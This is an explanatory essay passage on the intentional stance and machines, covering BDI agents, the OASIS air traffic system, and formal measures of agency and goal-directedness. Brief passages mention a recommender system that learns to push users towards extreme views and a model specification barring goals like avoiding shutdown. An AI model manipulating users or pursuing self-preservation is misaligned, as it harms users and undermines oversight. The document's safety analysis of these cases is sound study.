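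McCarthy made a stronger argument with the Game of Life, the grid of cells that Dennett later used for his chess-playing machine. He imagined robots that are made of cells and know the rule of their world and its exact starting state. They can simulate their world, but the simulation runs more slowly than the world, so it never catches up with the present. No cleverer method could predict every configuration, because a robot could use it to predict its own next move and then do something else. McCarthy concluded that a successful robot would have to predict the others by assuming that they do what they believe will achieve their goals, though he admitted that he had no idea how to prove this. Dennett's viewer, who watches from outside, could in principle calculate every move. A robot inside the world needs some shortcut, but McCarthy's argument doesn't show that beliefs and goals are the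 only one.

### Good and bad ascriptions

Anyone can invent beliefs for a machine, so McCarthy wanted criteria for criticising such ascriptions. He wrote *B*(*s*, *p*) for the claim that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. A particular choice of *B* amounts to a table of the machine's beliefs in each state. McCarthy doubted that any single formula could define belief for all machines, so he proposed tests that apply to the whole table.

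In a good table, the machine believes some obvious consequences of its other beliefs. Its beliefs change reasonably as information arrives and are as consistent as possible. If the table includes goals, the machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve them. If the machine communicates, its assertions should be among its beliefs unless we also ascribe to it a goal that involves lying. If two tables account for the same behaviour, the one with fewer beliefs is better. By this last test, a stone has no beliefs, and neither would Dennett's lectern.

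Two tables might still do equally well. McCarthy compared the problem to breaking a cipher. Nobody proves that a solution is unique, but people almost never find two, except for very short messages. He expected that they would just as rarely find two equally good tables for a system of practical interest. Dennett later assumed the opposite in his story of Brown and Jones, whose rival accounts of Ella succeed equally well for years. The thermostat is like a very short message because it does so little. McCarthy offered a second table for it, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and said it was not clear which table was better.

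### Newell's knowledge level

In *The Knowledge Level*, his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Allen Newell (1980) proposed adding this kind of description to the levels at which engineers already described a computer, such as electrical circuits, logic gates and programs. Someone working at one level could mostly ignore those below it. Newell placed the new level immediately above the program.

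A description at the knowledge level lists what a system knows, what its goals are and what actions it can take. We can predict the system's behaviour from this description using a principle of rationality: if the system knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will choose that action. Suppose a route-finding program has a road map and the goal of finding the shortest route to the station. If the map shows that the route over the bridge is shortest, the program will recommend it. Two programs with the same map and goal have the same knowledge-level description even if they store and search the map differently.

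This makes the knowledge level useful for design. An engineer can first specify what a system has to know and achieve, and then choose data structures and algorithms that deliver it. Dietterich also used the knowledge level to classify learning programs in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*. By his definition, a system learns at the knowledge level if the description of what it knows changes over time. A route-finder learns in this sense when it records that a bridge has closed, but not when it becomes faster by storing its past answers, because those answers already followed from its map.

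Dennett and Newell both predict a system's behavior by assuming it is rational, but Newell held that the levels of a computer system belong to the physical world and are not just an observer's point of view. Like Dennett's method, a description at Newell's "knowledge level" often leaves several actions open, and Newell accepted this incompleteness.

### Intentions as commitments

The principle of rationality also applies moment by moment. It predicts which action a system will choose given what it knows now, and does not account for a decision made an hour ago. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in a 1987 book that such decisions matter, and that an intention cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) treats this as a direct argument against two-part descriptions like Newell's.

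Intentions are subject to stricter rules than desires. A woman can want to spend the evening at the cinema and also want to stay at home, but it would be irrational for her to intend both when she knows she can't do both. Once she has decided on the cinema, the decision gives her some reason to go, even if she later sees a reason to stay in. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) explains why this resistance to revision helps anyone with limited time to think. She doesn't have to reconsider her evening every few minutes, and she can plan other things around the cinema trip.

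To build intentions into a machine, engineers had to know when it should give one up. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) builds a logic of intention around the conditions for dropping a goal. Roughly, a committed agent keeps a goal until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. This helps to separate what an agent intends from what it merely expects. A patient who intends to have a tooth filled expects pain, but if the filling is painless, she doesn't seek pain elsewhere.

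Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, reached the same three-part division from practical requirements. Their example was a program for managing air traffic. No single measurement reveals the whole state of the winds and the aircraft, so the program has to store information about them and update it. They called this store the program's beliefs, and it can be anything from a single variable to a database. The program also needs information about its objectives, which may conflict, and they called these its desires.

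Rao and Georgeff argued that a program needs intentions because the world changes while the program is calculating or acting. Classical decision theory requires a new choice after every change, which can use up the time available for acting. An ordinary computer program, once started, runs to the end however much has changed. Rao and Georgeff wanted a program that reconsiders after some changes but not all, so it must keep a record of the course of action it has currently chosen. They called this record the program's intentions, and their argument for it does not depend on whether the program resembles a person.

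### A delivery robot at a locked door

A BDI agent is a program whose data structures and control loop are organised as beliefs, desires and intentions. Rao and Georgeff's loop, with the handling of new information moved to the start, runs as follows:

1. Take in new events and update the beliefs.
2. Generate the options that the beliefs and desires now make available.
3. Choose among the options and record the choice as an intention.
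4. Carry out the next action that the intention calls for.
5. Drop any desire or intention that the agent has achieved or that has become impossible, and begin again.

The updating in step 1 has to keep the agent's beliefs consistent with new observations. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), a survey, describes a belief revision function that does this. For example, an agent that sees that a door is locked has to delete its belief that the door is open.

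Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel from a mailroom to a laboratory. The east route takes 60 seconds and passes through a door that the robot reaches after 40 seconds. The west route takes 150 seconds and has no door. The east door is unlocked nine times out of ten. If it is locked, the robot has to return to the mailroom and take the west route, for a total of 40 + 40 + 150 = 230 seconds. On average the east route therefore takes 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 230 = 77 seconds, much less than the west route's 150, so the robot chooses the east route.

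When the robot reaches the door, its sensor detects that the door is locked. The robot updates its beliefs and drops its plan for the east route, which is now impossible. It keeps the intention to deliver the parcel, because the route was only a means to that end. The west route will take another 190 seconds. Calling the porter would take about 200, with 180 spent waiting and 20 driving, so the robot turns round and takes the west route.

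Thirty seconds later the porter happens to unlock the door, and the building's computer reports it. The robot could reach the laboratory in 50 seconds by going back, or in 160 by carrying on. Whether it goes back depends on whether it reconsiders its options.

| Moment | Belief about the east door | Intention | Plan adopted for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the mailroom | Unlocked (assumed) | Deliver the parcel | East route |
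| At the door | Locked | Deliver the parcel | West route |
| Thirty seconds later | Unlocked | Deliver the parcel | East route if the robot reconsiders, otherwise west |

Rao and Georgeff distinguish agents by what makes them give up an intention. A blindly committed agent rejects any new belief or desire that conflicts with its commitment, so if it were delivering a parcel to a laboratory and found the door locked, it would keep trying the door. A single-minded agent accepts new beliefs and would turn back. But it doesn't let changes in its desires affect its commitments, so it would still deliver the parcel if the laboratory cancelled the order. An open-minded agent would stop in that case, because it lets changes in both its beliefs and its desires affect its commitments. Rao and Georgeff leave the choice to the designer, since different applications call for different kinds of commitment.

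Rao and Georgeff also showed how beliefs, desires and intentions relate to ordinary decision theory. The robot doesn't know whether the door is locked, so there are two possible worlds, one for each case. Each world contains a tree of the routes the robot could take. The robot's beliefs include the probability of each world, its desires include the value of each route, and its intentions contain only the best routes. Few programs do this calculation in full, because reasoning in the complete logic could take unlimited time. Rao and Georgeff's working systems store only simple facts about the present and choose from a library of plans that people wrote in advance.

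### How often to reconsider

Reconsidering takes time. Suppose the robot must stop for two seconds each time it reviews its options. If it did so after every second of travel on the 190-second detour, it would be stopped for 380 seconds and the trip would take 570. Reviewing every ten seconds would add only 38 seconds, but the robot might learn the news about the door later.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, measured this trade-off in a simplified version of a simulated world called the Tileworld. Holes appear on a grid and later disappear, and an agent scores points by reaching a hole before it disappears. They varied how fast the world changed, how long planning took, and how many steps of a plan the agent carried out before reconsidering, from one step (a cautious agent) to the whole plan (a bold agent). They judged each agent by the share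 of the available points it collected.

When the world changed slowly, bold agents did better, because cautious agents wasted time reviewing plans that were still good. When it changed fast, cautious agents tended to do better, because they noticed sooner that a hole had gone or that a new one had opened nearby. Frequent reconsideration does little harm when planning takes hardly any time. Agents also did better if they reconsidered in response to particular events, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for. The delivery robot could likewise review its route only when it receives information about a door.

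These results support Bratman's claim that commitment helps an agent with limited time, and show that the right amount of commitment depends on the environment. The Tileworld is very simple, though, and its agents could see the whole grid without spending any time on sensing. Later experiments with a fuller version also found that limiting reconsideration helped, but how much it helped varied considerably with the environment.

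### Landing aircraft at Sydney

OASIS, a system for advising air traffic controllers at Sydney airport, applied this design to a much harder problem. The Flow Director, the controller in charge of sequencing landings, had to estimate arrival times, set the landing order and tell pilots to speed up, slow down or wait in the air. In good weather, up to 60 aircraft landed in an hour. *The OASIS Air Traffic Management System* (Ljungberg and Lucas, 1992) describes a program with a separate agent for each approaching aircraft and five others for shared tasks such as sequencing and modelling the wind.

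The beliefs and goals in these agents are lines of code. One belief consists of the word "position", an aircraft's call sign, and its latitude and longitude. A goal consists of a condition, such as a speed of 150 knots for that aircraft, and a symbol in front that specifies whether the program should bring the condition about, test for it or wait for it. An intention is a plan that the agent has adopted, together with any smaller plans used to carry it out.

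Ljungberg and Lucas describe three aircraft of the same type approaching one runway, where landings must be at least three minutes apart. Without sequencing, S1 would land at 01:01, N at 01:02 and S2 at 01:03. The sequencing agent brings S1 forward by a minute and schedules the landings for 01:00, 01:03 and 01:06. N is then one minute late and S2 three minutes late, for a total delay of four minutes. If S1 kept its original time, the total would be six.

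Each aircraft's agent then works out how to meet its assigned time. N's agent offers either a path 7.5 nautical miles longer or a descent at 280 knots instead of 300. The Flow Director picks the slower descent. N later passes a radio beacon a minute behind schedule, and its agent proposes returning to 300 knots, which would still let N land at 01:03. If N had fallen further behind, its agent would have requested a new landing time, and S2 would have had to land later too.

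The sequencing agent is single-minded in Rao and Georgeff's sense, which means it keeps to its sequence until all the aircraft have landed or it believes that the next one can't meet its landing time. If the wind changes but all the aircraft can still land as planned, it doesn't start again. Rao and Georgeff report that by 1995 OASIS was running with live radar data in parallel trials at the airport, with up to seventy or eighty agents active at once. *OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling)*, a promotional page for the system, reports that the prototype successfully completed operational tests that April, but gives no figures for how much delay the system saved.

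The trial shows that a BDI program could handle a demanding task in real time, but not that the mental vocabulary was responsible, because nobody built the same system without it. Rao and Georgeff offer one comparison from another project, an air combat simulator. After its developers replaced rules written in Fortran with plans, the time needed to change a pilot's tactics fell from two months to less than a day. But the new version also used a higher-level programming language, which would have saved time even without the mental vocabulary.

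### When the labels are worth having

The word "belief" may add nothing if an engineer can apply it to any component. In *Agent-oriented programming*, the computer scientist Yoav Shoham (1993) gives the example of a light switch, which can be treated as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. We tell it what we want by flicking it. Shoham calls this description perfectly coherent but quite useless, because we understand the mechanism well enough to describe it more simply.

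He nevertheless based a style of programming on mental terms. Its programs consist of agents with beliefs, capabilities and commitments, which send each other messages such as requests, offers and refusals. In one of his examples, an airline's booking program confirms a passenger's seat and thereby commits to issuing a boarding pass on the day of the flight. When the passenger asks for a seat on a second flight that conflicts with the first, the program refuses, asks its supervisor for permission to make an exception, and passes on the supervisor's refusal.

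Shoham set three conditions for using mental terms such as "belief", to prevent the empty usage that others had already complained about. The term must have a precise theory that roughly matches its ordinary meaning. The component it describes must demonstrably obey that theory. The theory must also be of real use in analysing or designing the machine, a condition that the light switch fails.

Shoham's own example of success is a network of processors. Engineers were already reasoning informally that processor A doesn't yet know the network is working again, and that B won't send its next message because B knows that A doesn't know. They made "know" precise by defining a processor's knowledge as whatever is true in every state of the network compatible with the processor's own state. They could then prove that their procedures for exchanging messages worked. They could in principle have written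 the proofs without the word "know", but the statements would have been hard to follow.

The definition implies that a processor knows everything that follows logically from what it knows, which would be absurd for people. Stich's safety engineer, who failed to see what his data implied, shows how badly this idealisation can go wrong with humans. It was harmless for simple processors because the inferences they needed were easy. Shoham points out that it would be useless for cryptography, which depends on some consequences being too hard to work out. An engineer can check whether an idealisation suits a particular machine before relying on it, whereas Stich was criticising a theory that had to cover all believers at once.

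Shoham asks only that a mental term roughly match its ordinary meaning. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or “Intending” to Improve Cognitive Systems*, Will Bridewell of the US Naval Research Laboratory argues that designers have settled for too rough a match, because AI systems labelled with intentions leave out most of what intentional action involves. People expect products such as Siri and Alexa to behave like other people, and soon become frustrated because the software doesn't understand that people have goals. Bridewell would rather improve AI systems than stop using the word "intention" for them, and he proposes to measure progress by how fully they capture intention.

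A distinction from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe helps show what is missing. As *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) sets it out, we speak of intending to do something in future, of the intention with which someone acts, and of doing something intentionally. The delivery robot has something like the first two. It stores a plan for what to do next, and its program records that it is taking the west route to deliver the parcel. If a person scraped a wall on the way, she could tell us whether she had done it on purpose, through carelessness or because there was no other way past. The robot's intentions cover only the parcel and the route, so we can't use them to tell whether a scrape was an accident or a side effect that it accepted. This doesn't make the robot worse at delivering parcels, but Bridewell's criticism does mean that we can't assume everything about it that we would assume about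 a person with the same intention.

### Describing a language model's character

Bratman's theory still guides some work on AI agents, which are language models run in a loop with tools that turn their output into actions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) draws on it to argue that a system doesn't become more of an agent just because it can perform more actions, and that we have to interpret its behaviour through its intentions. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, worry that users have no standard way to tell how far an AI system functions like an intentional actor.

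The companies that train the leading language models now specify them partly in terms of values and character. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the kind of agent it wants its Claude models to be. The constitution uses words normally kept for people, such as "virtue" and "wisdom", and explains why. Anthropic expects Claude to reason with human concepts because it learned from human writing, and thinks some human-like qualities may be worth encouraging. OpenAI uses such terms more cautiously. A 2025 version of its Model Spec refers to the assistant's preferences, personality or values only in so far as its behaviour reflects them. It also prohibits the assistant from pursuing goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring computing power.

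The two justifications require different things of the machine. OpenAI's qualification resembles Dennett's early talk of belief-analogues. Anthropic makes the causal claim that a model trained on human writing will respond to human concepts somewhat as people do. If that is correct, describing a character to a model, unlike describing one to a thermostat, helps to produce that character.

Neither document works like a BDI program. The delivery robot's belief that the east door is locked is stored in memory, and the control loop reads that belief whenever it chooses a route. An engineer can inspect the belief, correct it and know that the correction will affect the next choice. A language model has no component called "honesty" that a programmer wrote and the rest of the program uses. Developers use a specification to produce and grade examples, and training adjusts billions of numbers until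 the model's answers fit better. The developers then have to test whether the model has the character they described.

An AI agent built on a language model may also write down a plan that anyone can read, and consult it as it works. But the model receives the plan only as further input and may depart from it, whereas the control loop in a BDI program makes the agent follow the plan it has adopted. If the delivery robot goes to the wrong room, its engineer can look for the false belief, as McCarthy recommended. When a language model misbehaves, its developers can change the specification or the training examples, but they have to retrain and retest the model to find out whether the change worked.

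## Mathematical tests for treating a system as an agent

The delivery robot's engineer can look up what the robot believes, but someone studying an animal, or a machine that nobody programmed by hand, often has only its behaviour to go on. Dennett advised treating such a system as an agent when this helps with prediction, but he gave no way to calculate how much it helps. Several groups of researchers have since proposed ways to do this.

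### Agent or device?

Suppose a system in a corridor with a reward at the right-hand end moves right eight times in a row. It may be seeking the reward, or it may just usually move right. If each move to the right has a probability of 0.9 under either explanation, the whole run has a probability of 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, under both. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely at the start should still think so, and more moves to the right wouldn't change that.

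Now somebody moves the reward to the left-hand end, and the system moves left three times. If it seeks the reward, those moves have a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. If it usually moves right, each move to the left has a probability of only 0.1, so the three together have a probability of 0.001. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives the probability that the system seeks the reward:

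0.729 / (0.729 + 0.001) ≈ 0.999

The two explanations predict different moves in the new situation, so three moves there are enough to tell them apart. No number of moves in the old situation could do this, which is why an observer learns more by changing the situation than by watching for longer.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made this kind of comparison into a general test. Its input is a record of what a system received and did at each step, and its output is the probability that the system is an agent. They describe a device directly, by a rule that leads from inputs to outputs. They describe an agent by its goal, and work out its behaviour by calculating the best way to reach that goal and allowing for random errors. Since an observer doesn't know which device or which agent it might be, they average over many of each. If the recorded actions have an average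 probability of *M*_d across the devices and *M*_g across the agents, and the two kinds start out equally likely, then

P(agent | record) = *M*_g / (*M*_d + *M*_g)

They tried the test on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device followed a fixed rule that set each move according to the kind of square in front of it and the direction of its last move. There are 4²⁴ such rules, or about 280 trillion. An agent had the goal of reaching one of the four balloons and took a best route to it, except when it made an error. Each score in the table is the negative natural logarithm of an average probability, so a lower score means a better description.

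| What the system did | Score as a device | Score as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

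The lead of 6.85 in the straight run to a balloon means odds of about 940 to 1. The system that took a slow route to a balloon is still classed as an agent, because few devices would have found that balloon at all. In another run, the system headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It scored 64.49 as a device and 92.14 as an agent with a single fixed goal. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, its agent score improved to 30.30.

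The test can strongly favour one description even when both are poor. For the random walk, it gives a probability of 0.92 that the system is a device, but assigning each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would have scored 138.6, better than either description. The result also depends on which goals are listed. One could say that the wall-follower wants to avoid walls, but the list included only the four balloons, so the test couldn't take that goal into account.

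A longer list creates other problems. Orseau and colleagues consider counting every possible program as a device and halving its weight for each extra bit of length. Nobody could carry out this calculation in full, and some of the programs would themselves contain a planner, so describing a system as an agent could never work much better than describing it as a device. One could also penalise devices for slow programs, but if agents' planning time is not penalised, almost everything may look like an agent. To offset this, Orseau and colleagues propose doubling the penalty on the length of an agent's goal. We cannot work out from the system under study how large such adjustments should be, and Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability is relative to the observer. Dennett, by contrast, thought that how well the stance works is an objective matter.

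The corridor example has the same weakness. The system might have a built-in rule to move to whichever side the reward is on, much as a moth flies towards a lamp. This rule gives a probability of 0.9 to all eleven moves, as seeking the reward does. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to change what the system's movements achieve.

### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit fits this definition because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe doesn't fit, since it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe. They object that Orseau and colleagues' test uses only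 what a system actually does and so might count the rock as an agent. They also point out that when a system makes a single choice between two options, its policy is too short for a goal to describe it more briefly.

The main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30, so right is better.

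The experimenter then changes one thing at a time and lets the mouse learn from repeated trials. If the cheese is on the right only a tenth of the time, left becomes the better choice. Left is also better if the cheese stays where it was but the ice sends the mouse the wrong way three times out of four. A mouse that switches to left in both cases is responding to the consequences of its choices.

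The same experiment works in the corridor. Suppose someone reverses the controls, so that the command "right" moves the system left. A system that seeks the reward will learn to give the opposite command, while one whose built-in rule links the reward's side to a command will keep going the wrong way.

Another experiment distinguishes what the mouse wants from what it uses as a means. The experimenter makes the chance of getting cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

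The full method takes a set of experiments in which someone changes how each part of a situation works, and produces a diagram that labels each variable as a decision, as something an agent wants, or as neither. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under five assumptions, two of which are demanding. Every agent has to notice each change and respond in the best possible way, and the experimenter has to be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way at all. This may be feasible in a software simulation, but it hardly ever is with people.

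Under this definition, a thermostat by itself isn't an agent. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the altered heater. Kenton and colleagues treat machines trained by trial and error the same way. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer changes. This fits Dennett's explanation of why the intentional stance works, which also relies on the process that shaped the system.

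Kenton and colleagues also use the method to check safety claims. A recommender system may learn to push users towards extreme views, because such users are easier to predict and so easier to show things they will click on. Earlier researchers proposed rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks, and judged that this would remove its incentive to change users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues ask whether the system's policy would change if users reacted differently to its recommendations. It would if the user model is built from past clicks, as it often is, so the incentive may remain.

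The method gives wrong answers when its assumptions fail. If a robot and a person share a goal, it treats all their decisions as those of one agent. The answer also depends on which variables the analyst includes. If the analyst models a mouse seeking cheese but leaves out the cheese, the method will identify being in a certain position as the mouse's final goal.

### How much a goal helps prediction

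Kenton and colleagues' method classifies a system as an agent or not. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure the degree to which a system pursues a goal. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two ways of predicting what a system will choose. One is to guess at random. The other is to assume that the system pursues a particular goal with some level of skill, and that its behaviour is otherwise as random as possible. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) In symbols,

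MEG = max over *q* of E[ Σ ( log *q*(*d* | *s*) − log (1/*n*) ) ]

Here *d* is the option the system chooses, *s* is the information it has when it chooses, and *n* is the number of options. The policy *q* is a prediction based on the goal, and there is one policy for each level of success the system could have. The sum covers all the system's decisions, and E is the average over outcomes under the system's actual behaviour. MEG is the average gain in predictive accuracy over random guessing, for whichever level of success predicts the behaviour best.

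For example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, equally often, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. For a single decision, the goal-based prediction makes each option's probability proportional to exp(*β* × its value), where a larger *β* means more skill. If *β* is the natural logarithm of 2, the two options get weights of 2 and ½, so the predicted probability of going towards the cheese is 2/2.5 = 0.8, which matches the mouse's behaviour. The average logarithm of the probability predicted for the mouse's actual choice is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. For random guessing it is ln 0.5 = −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

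The corridor shows how much the score depends on the situation. If the reward is always on the right, a system that moves right 90 per cent of the time has a MEG of about 0.37, whether it seeks the reward or just tends to move right. If the reward is on each side half the time, the system that seeks it still scores 0.37, but the one that tends to move right scores zero, because the reward's location no longer helps to predict that system's moves.

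MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score doesn't change when all the values are doubled or a constant is added to them. The score is zero for any goal that the system's actions can't affect. When nobody knows the goal, the analyst can search for the one that best predicts the behaviour. They tested the score with both a known goal and a searched-for goal, on a grid of forty squares with a cliff along one edge. When they enlarged the target area, the score for reaching it fell, because a system can more easily reach a large target by accident. When they searched for the best goal, the score stayed high, because the systems went to the nearest squares of the target and so looked strongly directed at those.

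Searching for a system's goal can mislead, because any system that never varies its response gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend measuring goals that concern something other than the system's own actions, and warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very informative. A low score doesn't prove much either, because the system may have a goal that nobody thought to measure.

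To compute MEG, an analyst must be able to run other policies in the same environment, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough. The score also applies only to the situations that the system usually meets, so two nearly identical systems can have very different scores if different first moves lead them to different places.

### Every system fits some description

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show that something like the goal of doing exactly what one does can always be attributed to a system. They ask which systems one can consistently describe as having beliefs and a goal. They assume that an observer knows exactly how a system would respond to every possible series of inputs, including the probabilities if it responds at random, and they ignore what is inside it.

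An observer describes a system in terms of beliefs and a goal by imagining an environment for it and a signal that marks success. The imagined environment represents what the system believes about the world, so it need not resemble the real one. The description is permissible if no other behaviour would have a better chance of producing the signal at least once in that environment. The test's output is the set of all permissible descriptions.

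Every system has at least one description under which it acts optimally. If the imagined environment signals success whatever the system does, even a random system does as well as possible. Requiring that the description fit only one behaviour rules out such empty cases. McGregor and colleagues prove that the systems with such a description are exactly the deterministic ones, which always respond in the same way to the same history of inputs.

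The first direction of the proof shows that a system that acts at random can't be the only optimal one. Such a system is a mixture of deterministic systems, and its chance of success is an average of theirs, so if it has the highest possible chance, they all must too. Conversely, for any deterministic system, the observer can imagine an environment in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour makes success impossible, so only that behaviour is optimal. Dennett's lectern, which supposedly wants to stay exactly where it is, therefore passes this test.

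McGregor and colleagues present the result as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues, who hoped to recognise agents by their behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), which contains the proofs, questions whether this is possible even in principle. But the theorem concerns which descriptions are possible, while Orseau and colleagues give some descriptions more weight than others and calculate which are probable. McGregor and colleagues say that their framework has no way to rank descriptions, and they doubt that it would often be useful to describe a real agent as believing that it must do exactly what it does. The notion of a real pattern suggests ranking shorter descriptions higher, which would count against this one because it is as long as a full list of what the system does.

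McGregor and colleagues also show that observers can disagree about a system's beliefs even when they agree about everything it does. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once. After its first step, there is a 90 per cent chance that it has already succeeded, in which case action A would bring a second success. If it hasn't succeeded, only action B will help. The system can't tell which is the case, so it should choose B, the only action that can still make a difference. One observer can say that the system believes it hasn't succeeded yet. Another can say that it is 90 per cent sure it has, but chooses B in case it hasn't. The researchers prove that both kinds of description remain permissible as the system receives new information.

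These results assume unlimited reasoning and memory. When a system's reasoning or memory is limited, the best policy can require acting at random. Suppose a driver must take the second of two identical exits to get home but can't remember whether he has already passed the first. If he always exits, he takes the first, and if he never exits, he misses both. He does best by tossing a coin at each exit, which gives him a one in four chance of getting home. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such limits may eventually help explain why some descriptions in terms of beliefs and goals are better than others.

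### Opposite goals behind the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a result about people that also applies to machines. They asked whether an AI system could learn what people want by observing what they do. People make mistakes, so their behaviour depends on both a reward function *R*, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The system can observe only the policy *π* = *p*(*R*), and must recover *p* and *R* from it.

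Suppose the system in the corridor now always moves towards the reward, without any errors. Each of the following accounts explains this.

| What the system wants | How it chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| To reach the reward | Takes the best action for getting what it wants | Moves towards the reward |
| To stay away from the reward | Takes the worst action for getting what it wants | Moves towards the reward |
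| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule | Moves towards the reward |

Moving the reward doesn't distinguish the three accounts, because they all predict the same moves wherever it is. Wiring the controls backwards would rule out a simple fixed rule, but not a longer rule that also covers the new wiring. The system that wants to avoid the reward and always chooses badly would adapt to the new wiring just as the rational one would.

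Researchers already knew of two other reasons why behaviour doesn't determine a reward function, but both are less serious. Doubling every reward doesn't matter, since the best action stays the same. And if a system is known to be rational, an observer can resolve the remaining doubts by watching it in enough different environments, as when somebody moves the reward in the corridor. When nobody knows how rational the system is, watching it in more environments doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and so has nothing left to learn from behaviour.

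This goes further than Dennett's story of Brown and Jones, whose rival accounts of Ella eventually led to different predictions. Armstrong and Mindermann's alternatives always lead to the same predictions, but a machine designed to help the person would act in opposite ways depending on which it used. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, without further assumptions, any policy such a machine follows will fall short under some possible reward function by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

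### Why simplicity doesn't choose

Preferring the simplest account gives little reason to reject the one on which the system wants nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Any pair that explains the behaviour can also generate it, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The account on which the system wants nothing consists of that program and a short statement that the reward is always zero, so it is close to the shortest account possible.

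An account of a real person that we would accept is probably longer, because it has to describe the person's mistakes. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to specify the size of such effects for each person. If we preferred short programs, we would then tend to conclude that people want nothing, or that they want to do exactly what they do.

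Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the empty accounts are short in any programming language that handles a few basic operations concisely. They can only conjecture that a sensible account is longer, because nobody has defined "sensible" precisely. One piece of evidence for the conjecture is that cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and individuals change their minds about which choices are rational. If those judgements add information that isn't in the behaviour, a program needs extra length to include them.

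Even if the conjecture is wrong, simplicity can't distinguish a sensible account from its opposite. Adding two minus signs turns a rational planner with a reward into an anti-rational planner with the opposite reward, and hardly changes the program's length. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider counting a program's running time and requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, but neither solves the problem.

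### Assumptions that restore an answer

To get an answer, one has to assume something about how the system plans or what it is likely to want. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative, because they include a view of what counts as approximately rational behaviour and can't come from observation alone. The other tests already contain some. Orseau and colleagues' agents all plan by finding the best route and departing from it at random, and in the experiments they have only four possible goals. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents respond to every change in the best possible way. MEG doesn't show whether a system wants the thing it is directed at, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always reaches it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could give a negative score to any system that does worse than chance, but reading that score as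 dislike of the cheese requires assuming that the mouse isn't simply a very bad planner.

McCarthy's requirement that a machine mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals is another such assumption. It rules out the system that wants to avoid the reward and always chooses badly, but not the one that wants to do exactly what it does.

Research on learning preferences usually assumes noisy rationality, which means that people are more likely to choose better actions and that their mistakes are random. This excludes the anti-rational planner, but it gives wrong results when mistakes follow a pattern. Under this assumption, the old chess program that gave up pawns whenever it was about to lose a piece would seem to enjoy giving up pawns. Some researchers therefore specify particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead, and infer them together with the preferences. Others start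 from noisy rationality and let the data adjust the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann find this last approach promising and expect useful assumptions to lie between full rationality and mere simplicity.

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour alone. These shared assumptions help explain why Dennett's four steps seem so easy to apply to other people. Someone who applies the steps to an unfamiliar machine makes the same assumptions with less reason to think they hold.

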